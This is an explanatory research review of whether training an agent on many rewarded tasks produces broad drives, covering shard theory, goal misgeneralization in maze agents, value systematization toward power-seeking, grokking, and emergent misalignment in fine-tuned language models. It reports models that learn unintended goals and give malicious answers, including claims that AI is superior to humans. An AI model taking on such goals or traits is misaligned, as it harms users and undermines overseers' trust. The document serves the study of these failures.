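Teh and colleagues reported a similar problem when a single network learned eight mazes at once. Some runs never learned well, and others improved and then got worse, which the researchers attributed to interference between tasks. Agents trained with a default policy were more stable. But on eight laser-tag games, which differed more from one another, training a separate agent for each game worked better than the usual ways of sharing a network. The default-policy agents did not significantly outperform the separate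 agents.

One task can also dominate the others. If an agent solves an easy task before it has found any reward in the harder ones, the default policy copies the easy solution and pulls the policies for the other tasks towards it. Teh and colleagues added the bonus for random actions partly to prevent this. Without the bonus, the agent could end up with a tendency that affects its behaviour on every task but came from only one. A broad tendency is therefore not enough to show that an agent has compressed many rewards.

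A large network may have little need to save space. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up useless keys in text mazes, has roughly 20 billion weights. Even at one bit per weight, it could hold the 5,000-bit version of the coin learner four million times over. Sharing can still help a large network learn, because when twenty errands use one coin routine, practice on any of them improves it for the rest. This probably helped the agents with a default learn faster in the two rooms. But this benefit doesn't favour running the routine when coins are useless.

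### World models are necessary, but drives may not be

There is one thing that a sufficiently general agent provably has to learn. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

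$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a shop has lamps in stock on 70% of visits, independently each time. The agent must visit 100 times, and its first move commits it to betting that it will find lamps either on at most k visits or on more than k. A competent agent bets on more than k when k is low and on at most k when k is high. A perfect agent switches at around k = 70, so the switching point reveals the 70% rate. With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.07.

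Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" loosely. Here the term means only an approximation of these probabilities. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the network stores it as a separate part. The theorem also requires goals that take more than one step, since an agent that is optimal only for goals it can reach with its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

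The original proof assumes that the agent never acts randomly and can observe the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, although the proof requires δ to be below a half for agents that act randomly. Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that can achieve a smaller range of goals.

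This result does not imply a similar theorem for drives. The stock of lamps matters in the same way for every goal that involves lamps, so an agent must have learned what the stock is to succeed at many goals. A drive favours some outcomes whatever the goal, and for some goals in a wide range, this leads to failure. For example, an agent that turns aside for a coin fails if its goal is to enter the shop on the next step. A perfectly competent agent could therefore never let a drive lower its chance of success, and a nearly perfect one could do so only slightly.

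The theorem is compatible with some drives, though. Some of its goals require the agent to reach a state but set no deadline. An agent told to deliver a lamp could first pick up every coin in town and still succeed every time. An agent with no interest in coins would also succeed, and the two would have equally accurate world models.

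## Shard theory and values learned in context

Shard theory is an account of how a competent agent's values, such as an interest in coins, depend on what its training strengthened. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also worked on the POWER theorems, proposed it to explain where human values come from. Its supporters also apply it to artificial learners, and they expect training to produce many values, each active mainly in situations like those where it once led to reward.

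### From a reward to a shard

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward circuitry activates when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily the next time the friend is nearby. The result is a "friendship-shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active around the friend and mostly inactive elsewhere.

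*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, suggests that the brain could plausibly follow a crude rule of strengthening whatever it has computed in the last thirty seconds, except what it was already computing before that. When a baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue, the rule strengthens reaching for red discs. It also strengthens crying, if crying brought the lollipop closer, and any twitches the baby happened to make. The twitches gain little in the long run because they don't reliably precede sugar, but every habit that makes sugar even slightly more likely keeps some influence.

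According to the theory, the rule has to be crude because the genome can specify only simple rewards. Genes can make a brain respond to sugar on the tongue, but they can't attach a reward to friendship or money because a newborn has no concept of either. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a claim-by-claim review, reports one argument for this view, which is that people value things that didn't exist where humans evolved, such as photographs of their past. This rules out an inborn reward for money, but curiosity could still be inborn as a reward for novelty, because a brain that predicts its next sensation can measure its own error without any concept of what surprised it.

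Pope and Turner also deny that a learner necessarily aims at reward. Reward changes the policy, but the changed policy need not include any representation of reward. The review describes a thought experiment in which the reward function is replaced with one that never gives any reward. Under some learning algorithms, the policy would then stop changing and the agent would keep behaving as before. People don't simply pursue reward either. Most avoid heroin, even though they know it would strongly stimulate their reward circuitry, because addiction wouldn't serve anything they value now.

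### How coins could become valued

Many learning algorithms improve their value estimates after every step with the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

where s′ is the next situation and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The bracket compares what the learner expects now with what it expected one step earlier. In the coin town, the first deliveries raise the value of standing at the customer's door with the right item. Later ones raise the value of being at the shop with money, which leads to the door, and then the value of picking up a coin, which leads to the shop. Secondary reinforcement in animals works in much the same way.

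Some algorithms use the same bracketed expression to train the policy, making actions more likely if they lead to a situation with a higher estimate. Once the estimates have moved back to coins, picking up a coin strengthens the habit of picking up coins even on a day when no delivery follows, so the learner treats the means as if it were valuable in itself.

The learner also gets more chances to learn about a cue that many tasks share. After 200 deliveries, ten of each item, it has had ten chances to learn about lamps and 200 to learn about coins. It has also met coins in more streets and on more kinds of errand. A coin shard would therefore be active in most of the situations the learner knows, which makes it a good candidate for a general drive.

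Shard theory predicts that a bundle of narrower values forms first. A beginner rewarded for delivering coins has a response to a glint on the pavement outside the bakery, and perhaps another to the bowl by the fountain, but no single representation of coins. Each delivery strengthens the responses that led to it. Each response stays useful in its own place, so there is no training pressure to remove it or merge it with the others. A broader disposition can form later, as the responses link into longer chains and come to share a way of recognising coins, but it would exist alongside the older habits.

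Like anything else in the value function, this kind of liking fades if the learner keeps encountering coins that lead to no reward, because the bracketed term then becomes negative. The liking can persist if learning has stopped, or if the learner never encounters coins in situations where they are useless.

### Keys, corners and cheese

Researchers have studied such leftover values under the name *goal misgeneralization*, in which a learner stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of a stretch of behaviour τ:

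$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

The test compares two probabilities. The first is the probability of the behaviour if the learner is pursuing some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights η. The second is its probability if the learner is following some fixed rule d that isn't aimed at anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the learner earns little reward in the new situation but the first probability is higher than the second. In a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. It gave a probability of 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

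The Keys and Chests agent shows how an instrumental object can become valued. It gathered every key even though it could use only half of them. Keys were scarce in its training mazes, so every extra key could open another chest. The agent never encountered a worthless key, so it had no chance to learn that keys could be worthless. Langosco and colleagues add that keys provide a less sparse signal than opened chests, which may have made them easier to learn about.

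The agent's occasional attempts to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory fit shard theory especially well. It already had those keys, so a desire to own keys can't explain the behaviour, but a learned response to the sight of a key can. The experiment involved only one task, in which keys had only one use, so it shows that a means can become attractive but not that it becomes more attractive when many tasks share it.

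Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked for shard-like values in another of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent was a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese always lay within a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

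Which goal the mouse pursued depended partly on the layout. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in each maze. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. A planner that only minimized steps would ignore straight-line distance. The mouse seems to have pursued cheese more readily when the cheese was close by in the image, as we would expect if context activates its values.

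They found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking circuits that they hadn't found.

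They could also alter the two goals separately. Subtracting the difference that cheese made to the activations weakened cheese-seeking, adding a similar difference for the corner strengthened corner-seeking, and doing both at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference didn't strengthen cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference didn't weaken corner-seeking, so each goal could be adjusted in only one direction with this method.

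The mouse was rewarded only for reaching cheese, yet it acquired two goals, because the cheese and the corner had always appeared together. A learner can therefore acquire more values than it has kinds of reward. This is the reverse of compression, in which many rewards produce one value.

A small change in training is sometimes enough to break such a link. The coin in CoinRun normally lay at the right-hand end, and moving it to a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. The maze agents, however, continued to use location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

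### One goal after another

Modern AI systems are trained in several stages, so values learned in one stage could affect the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small networks in eight-by-eight mazes. Each maze contained an object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. The twelve possible objects came from three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps. Copies of them then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps, bringing the total to 108 agents.

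For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess player's rating. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 90% of the pairs that they hadn't been fitted to.

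Agents trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds after 3 million steps in which neither brought any reward. The value update allows this persistence because the second set of mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the agents never learned that blue diamonds had become worthless. Pigeons in the token experiments, by contrast, could still earn tokens after the tokens could no longer be exchanged for anything, and they soon stopped working for them.

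When two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal made the agent value that feature more and limited how much it valued the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue that appears with it.

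Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent by ten numbers, w, which determine how much it values each colour and shape. Training on a goal with features φ changes them to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi\cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\;S^{\top}\phi$$

The product φ·Sw is how much the agent already values the goal, and τ⁻¹ is the level at which training stops changing that value. The numerator is therefore the shortfall in the goal's value, which is shared among the features that make up the goal. The matrix S describes which features the network learns quickly and which it tends to confuse.

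Suppose that the target is 1, all values start at zero, and the network learns every feature equally fast without confusing any of them. Each stage then divides the shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

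In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when its stage begins, because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally, so red rises to 0.75 and cross reaches only 0.25. Diamond stays at 0.5, since the second stage doesn't affect it. The third row shows that the order of the goals matters.

Real networks learn some features faster than others. In the fitted model, a cross had more than five times the learning rate of black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. This helps explain why an agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The cue that becomes the value seems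 to depend on both the particular features and the type of network.

For the full test, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. With one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference. A version that used only the last goal was right in 77%, so earlier training matters. Accuracy was 87% for a version that used both goals but left out their order, so order accounts for little of the overall variation.

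The equation can be extended to the question of general drives. Suppose a learner trains on a series of goals that share one feature, and each goal also has a feature of its own. The first stage gives the shared feature 0.5, the second raises it to 0.75, and after k stages it has a value of

$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

After the learner trains on five goals one at a time, the shared feature has a value of 0.97 and the fifth goal's own feature has 0.03. If the learner instead trains on twenty such goals mixed together, the shared feature ends up at 20/21, or about 0.95, and each of the others at about 0.05. A broad value can therefore dominate without any penalty on description length, because a shared feature receives credit in every task and leaves little for the others. Training on the goals one at a time also produces a bundle of the sort shard theory predicts, since the first goal's own feature stays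 at 0.5.

Brown and Young used at most two goals and trained each agent only once. Their shared features also belonged to the rewarded object, whereas a coin is something the learner needs on the way to the reward. Still, one of their results suggests the same thing. Most agents ignored most objects, but those trained on a wider range of features pursued more objects.

Unrewarded objects that share the feature would work against this. If the maze also contains a red ring that brings no reward, the model lowers the value of the ring's features, including red. In the coin town, errands where coins are a waste of time would have the same effect.

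### Disputes about the theory

*Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, a critical summary by LawrenceC, contrasts the theory with Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, which includes built-in social instincts. In shard theory, a baby learns to listen to authority because doing so has led to simple rewards. In the discussion, Byrnes more or less accepted that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions can be innate, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. He says the disgust reaction is innate, but people learn many of its triggers. He thinks some simple innate reactions probably also contribute to the human tendency to form status hierarchies, but he doesn't know what they are.

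If Byrnes is right, humans' broad concern with status could have grown from a few innate reactions to other people, which artificial learners would lack. The human concern with status would then be poor evidence that a network trained on many tasks would develop a similar one.

Another dispute is whether networks contain what shard theory implies, which is fairly separate circuits that each favour certain actions and whose influences add up to a decision. A network could instead classify its situation and produce a single response, with no competition between values. It could also be so interconnected that no part of it corresponds to one value. The evidence from research on network internals is mixed. In image classifiers, detectors for complex things such as dogs depend on many shared simpler detectors, while in language models researchers have isolated some circuits that do one specific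 job. The cheese channels support shard theory, but they come from a small maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters.

The theory may also predict too little. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out that if "shard" is just a name for the computations that were useful for getting reward, then finding them in a trained agent confirms nothing. The review grants that the idea makes interesting predictions about people and encourages researchers to ask what training strengthens. It also reports that Turner thinks calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. Brown and Young's model shows what a more testable version could look like, because the model would have failed if first-stage goals had had no lasting effect.

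Supporters and critics both expect values to change once an agent can reflect on them. *Shard Theory* describes reflection as a search for one policy that satisfies each existing value in the situations it covers. That policy can do anything in situations none of them covers. Suppose the coin learner likes coins in the street, has no reaction to coins in a bank, and notices the inconsistency. It could decide to want coins everywhere, or dismiss its liking for street coins as a quirk. Either choice would make it consistent, and its training doesn't determine which it will make. Reflection could therefore merge narrow values into a general drive or get rid of them.

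Supporters reply that existing values influence how the agent changes. In one of their examples, a person turns down an offer from a top law school because going there would strengthen an egotistical streak they dislike. But some values may have more influence than others. If every errand requires thought, every reward also strengthens habits such as checking the facts or looking for more information. By the time the learner can reflect, these habits could outweigh anything it learned about lamps, which is another way curiosity might become general. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026, one contributor argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well but will probably stop fitting as they become more intelligent and reflective.

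LawrenceC raises a different possibility, that the value many tasks share is reward itself. A learner with one task can rely on a cue such as a coin or a corner. As tasks become more varied, fewer of these cues always accompany reward, so training should increasingly favour agents that represent reward and pursue it directly. In the coin town, adding errands that don't need coins would make coins an unreliable guide to reward.

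Turner replies that training can strengthen only what an agent has done. Suppose a glitch in the video game StarCraft gave an enormous reward for a sequence of 300 precise actions. Even an agent trained to maximise reward would almost certainly never happen on that sequence, so training could never strengthen it. In the same exchange, Turner gives a roughly 2 to 5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they give reward at least some weight for its own sake. He describes himself as confused about how this works in people.

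## Whether networks prefer one broad rule to many narrow ones

In *Value systematization*, Ngo argues that training, as well as reflection, could merge narrow values, because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. He expects an advanced AI system to start out with values close to the behaviour that earned it reward, such as curiosity, gaining access to more tools and stockpiling resources. The system might then come to treat all three as special cases of one simpler value, gaining power over the world.

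This is the most direct statement of the compression idea. It goes further than Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in which agents want power as a means to other goals, because Ngo's agents would want power for its own sake. One commenter found this less plausible, arguing that human movements that seek power usually want it to help people or change a system. Ngo replied that an agent's final goals will probably be related to whatever training rewarded, which probably includes curiosity, tools and resources.

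The shortest rule that covers the coin learner's twenty errands is *bring customers what they ask for*, so merging the errands would produce a learner that fulfills requests, not one that hoards. Seeking power can become the shortest rule only if the learner already values several means, such as coins, tools and maps, for their own sake. The argument therefore assumes that something like the value updates in shard theory has already happened.

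### Simplicity against conservatism

Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, the preservation of existing values and goals. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. It is very simple, but its followers have to accept conclusions that clash with their original intuitions. In other areas, people hardly systematize at all. For example, few feel any urge to unify their tastes in food.

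Gradient descent, the usual training method, could make a network conservative because each step changes the weights only slightly. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data to learn from, so they benefit more from simplicity.

A preference for simplicity can also make a value narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. Suppose a system that values acquiring resources gets further training in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns just as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if money is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. So a preference for simplicity isn't enough to predict general drives. The outcome also depends on what the later tasks have in common and which concepts the system already has.

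The main objection in the discussion is that an agent has no reason to let a summary replace its values. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and W sums them up, it can use W for quick estimates and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that narrow values often leave conflicts unsettled, and that a broader value can settle them. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could also follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. A third compared moral skill to chess, where experts develop more fine-grained rules with more exceptions as they improve.

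These objections are strong against an agent that chooses to simplify itself, but gradient descent can change an agent's values whether or not the agent agrees. It will merge the coin learner's values if the merged version earns as much reward and is easier for the network to represent. It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The first commenter noted that people seem to systematize their values mostly when they do moral philosophy, which is very different from gradient descent.

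Ngo himself raised a further difficulty, which is that a simple value may need a more complex world-model. *Maximise welfare* is a short rule, but following it means predicting how each action affects everyone. *Gain power* also requires complex predictions, whereas the learner can recognise a coin at a glance. Ngo suggests that an agent can work out useful subgoals once and store them, which spreads the computation over many decisions. He also argues that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has, so a system that already uses a concept of power to predict the world could adopt it as a value with little added complexity. He thinks a full answer needs a better definition of simplicity. In *distributed vs centralized agents*, he says much of his more recent thinking has been about agents made up of fairly autonomous parts, which he considers less efficient than centralized agents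 but more robust.

### Grokking and the price of a rule

Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values". In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, it starts getting the new ones right too.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace this to *weight decay*, a common addition to training that penalises large weights:

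$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights, and the *parameter norm* ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first term falls as the network assigns higher probability to correct answers, which usually takes larger weights, and the second term rises as the weights grow. Training therefore favours whichever internal mechanism gives correct answers the highest probability for a given norm. Varma and colleagues call this property of a mechanism its *efficiency*.

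A mechanism that memorises has to store more with every new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows. A general rule already covers the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Memorising is therefore more efficient only when the training set is below a critical size. Grokking happens when the rule is more efficient but slower to learn. In a simulation where Varma and colleagues made the general rule less efficient than memorising, the network never adopted it.

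The same reasoning would apply to the number of tasks. Suppose each narrow rule, such as *on lamp errands, pick up coins*, needs weights whose squares add up to 1, and the broad rule *pick up coins* needs 4. The narrow rules have the smaller total for three errands, but for twenty they total 20, while the broad rule stays at 4. Adding the condition *unless the shops are shut* to the broad rule might raise its total to 5. Weight decay, like the earlier count in bits, would therefore favour sharing one rule across errands much more strongly than it would favour dropping the condition.

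Varma and colleagues also predicted and confirmed the reverse process, *ungrokking*. When they further trained a network that had learned the general rule on a much smaller set of examples, it went back to memorising. Ungrokking closely resembles value concretization, and it suggests that a broad rule may not survive later training on only a few tasks. When the training set is near the critical size, a network can also end up partly applying the rule and partly memorising. One such network levelled off at 83% accuracy on new examples.

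A large training set doesn't guarantee that a network finds the shortest rule. Ngo's examples of systematized beliefs include Newton's mechanics, which physicists came to see as a special case of general relativity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would discover Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

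They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

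A single short law would have covered all these systems, but the network behaved as if it had a collection of local rules. This is evidence against the idea that networks generally compress many cases into one principle. It isn't decisive, because the network didn't need to calculate a force to predict orbits. Kepler predicted them accurately from the geometry of ellipses, and the network may also have found a compact geometric method.

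Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello often made mistakes when asked to reconstruct the board. But the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one, so the networks had kept mainly the information their training task required.

### A narrow lesson that spread

The closest measurement of a preference for broad rules comes from language models. Jan Betley and colleagues found that *fine-tuning* OpenAI's GPT-4o (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to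 learn from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why models become generally bad when they could learn just the task. (This is Edward Turner, not the Alex Turner of shard theory.) They fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Some answers were sexist, and in others the model said AI was superior to humans.

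The researchers then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, first by mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. At one thirteenth, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also rarely gave bad medical advice (less than 5% of the time).

The researchers succeeded when they directly penalized changes outside medicine. During fine-tuning, they compared the model's predictions on non-medical questions with those of the original model, and added the difference to the training loss. Teh and colleagues used a similar penalty to pull separate policies towards a shared default, but here it kept the medical training from affecting the model's other answers. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to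 the general test questions. The network could therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training didn't find it.

### Efficiency and stability

To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions of the same form. They used fine-tuning to make three pairs, all acting on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In one pair, each solution was a list of numbers added to the model's activations. In the other two, each solution was a small set of extra weights, and the sets in one pair were much larger than those in the other.

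They measured efficiency by scaling each learned change by a range of factors and recording the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to the model, measured by its norm, to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solutions' lowest loss.

For stability, they mixed each learned change x with a random change y at right angles to it:

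$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

If the random change is the same length as the original change, so is their mixture, and only its direction differs. At a noise level of ε = 0.5, the mixture keeps 87% of the original change and adds half of the random one. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When the researchers took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, the models went back to being generally misaligned.

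It is odd that a model should get better at giving bad medical advice by being bad at everything. One possible reason is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and the training loss heavily punishes the occasional miss. Say the narrow model gives the target word a probability of 0.9 when it recognises the question and 0.001 when it doesn't, while the general model always gives it 0.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the narrow model misses 5% of questions, its average loss is

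$$-0.95\ln 0.9 - 0.05\ln 0.001 \approx 0.45$$

compared with 0.22 for the general model. The narrow model does better only if it misses fewer than about 1.7% of questions. But language models are very good at telling when a question is medical, so this may not be the full explanation.

These measurements are direct evidence about whether a learner would drop the condition on a useful habit. In the coin town, storing one exception took only a few bits. But results from the medical models suggest that a condition can be harder for a network to implement than its length in bits implies, because it also has to work reliably and withstand small changes to the weights. This is the best evidence so far that training can favour a broad disposition even when a narrow one would fit the task.

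The amount of data also seems to matter, as it does in grokking. Soligo and colleagues found that they could train narrowly misaligned models without the penalty by repeating a few examples many times. They used about 4 examples for the smaller set of extra weights and 15 to 25 for the larger. With so few, memorising may have been easier than adopting a general trait. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

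Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. If some schedules had led to a narrow solution, those runs would have behaved clearly better on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. They found no such runs. But a narrow solution could still exist, because all the schedules they tried may have led to the same kind of solution.

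Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have no strong theoretical grounding and that they didn't test whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

These models are even weaker evidence about general drives. The compression idea is that many narrow lessons merge into a general one, but these models learned a single narrow lesson, giving bad medical advice, which then spread to other behavior. They also learned by imitating example answers, not by earning rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning too, so the effect doesn't depend on imitation, but that still isn't training on many different rewards.

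The models acquired a trait rather than a goal, since a model can answer questions maliciously without wanting any particular outcome or sacrificing anything to get it. Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious and non-agentic.

The trait may not last long either. Wang and colleagues restored a model's alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an even faster recovery, but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Some repaired models pass ordinary tests but misbehave again when a prompt contains cues from the harmful data, a pattern that looks more like a shard than a general drive.

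### Other reasons for the spread

A general solution could require little additional learning because the model already has most of it. Before fine-tuning, a language model has learned from human writing what malicious characters are like. Wang and colleagues found several "misaligned persona" features in the models' activations, and one representing a toxic persona most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share a small set of directions that already exists in the original model. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

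On this account, the general solution wins because the model already learned it from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning brings it out. Any compression happened during pretraining. This fits Ngo's point that simplicity depends on existing concepts. Pretraining text also includes a great deal about curious and power-hungry characters, so a few narrow rewards might bring out those traits just as easily. The coin learner has no pretraining, so it would have to build the broad concept from its errands.

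Misalignment might spread without any preference for simplicity. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If training pushes the activations along one feature's direction, any feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it gets 30% of the push. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) reports that features tied to misalignment-inducing data lie closer to harmful features than features tied to other data do. Filtering out the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. If overlap is the main cause, a learner could acquire a broad tendency as a side effect, whether or not that tendency summarised its tasks.

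Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by making a model forget some of the good behaviour it learned in safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions and found some broad misalignment even with the highest-rated answers, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. Nothing in good chemistry answers favours a bad character, so a merged trait can't easily explain the misalignment that they caused.

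Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the trait is general. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned models' answers became less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

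Li and colleagues also tested whether different harmful datasets produce the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues had found that the directions associated with misalignment were very similar across datasets, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues found similar values for datasets of advice or ordinary chat, but in one model the average similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the version of that model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

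The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer. For three of the four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer. Still, the graded pattern matters for general drives. If a preference for gathering resources spread the same way, it would be strongest in tasks that resembled its training and weaker in less familiar ones, whereas a single merged value should apply wherever there was power to gain.

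## Language models trained on many rewarded tasks

A more direct test of the compression idea requires a learner that earns reward on many different tasks. The largest such learners are language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check.

Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model receives a problem x and writes an answer y, and a fixed rule f compares the answer with a reference y\*. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the average result:

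$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(y, y^*)\big]$$

In mathematics, f might be 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. In programming, it might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests. The objective is the same as the coin learner's, but with far more tasks.

A broad motive in the finished model may come from pretraining on human writing rather than from these rewards. The model may also be role-playing a character that the prompt suggests. Only a motive that the rewards produced would support the compression idea. Researchers can partly separate these sources by comparing copies of one model that share the same pretraining but come from different points in later training, and by changing the prompt while keeping the model the same.

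### Instrumental reasoning over one training run

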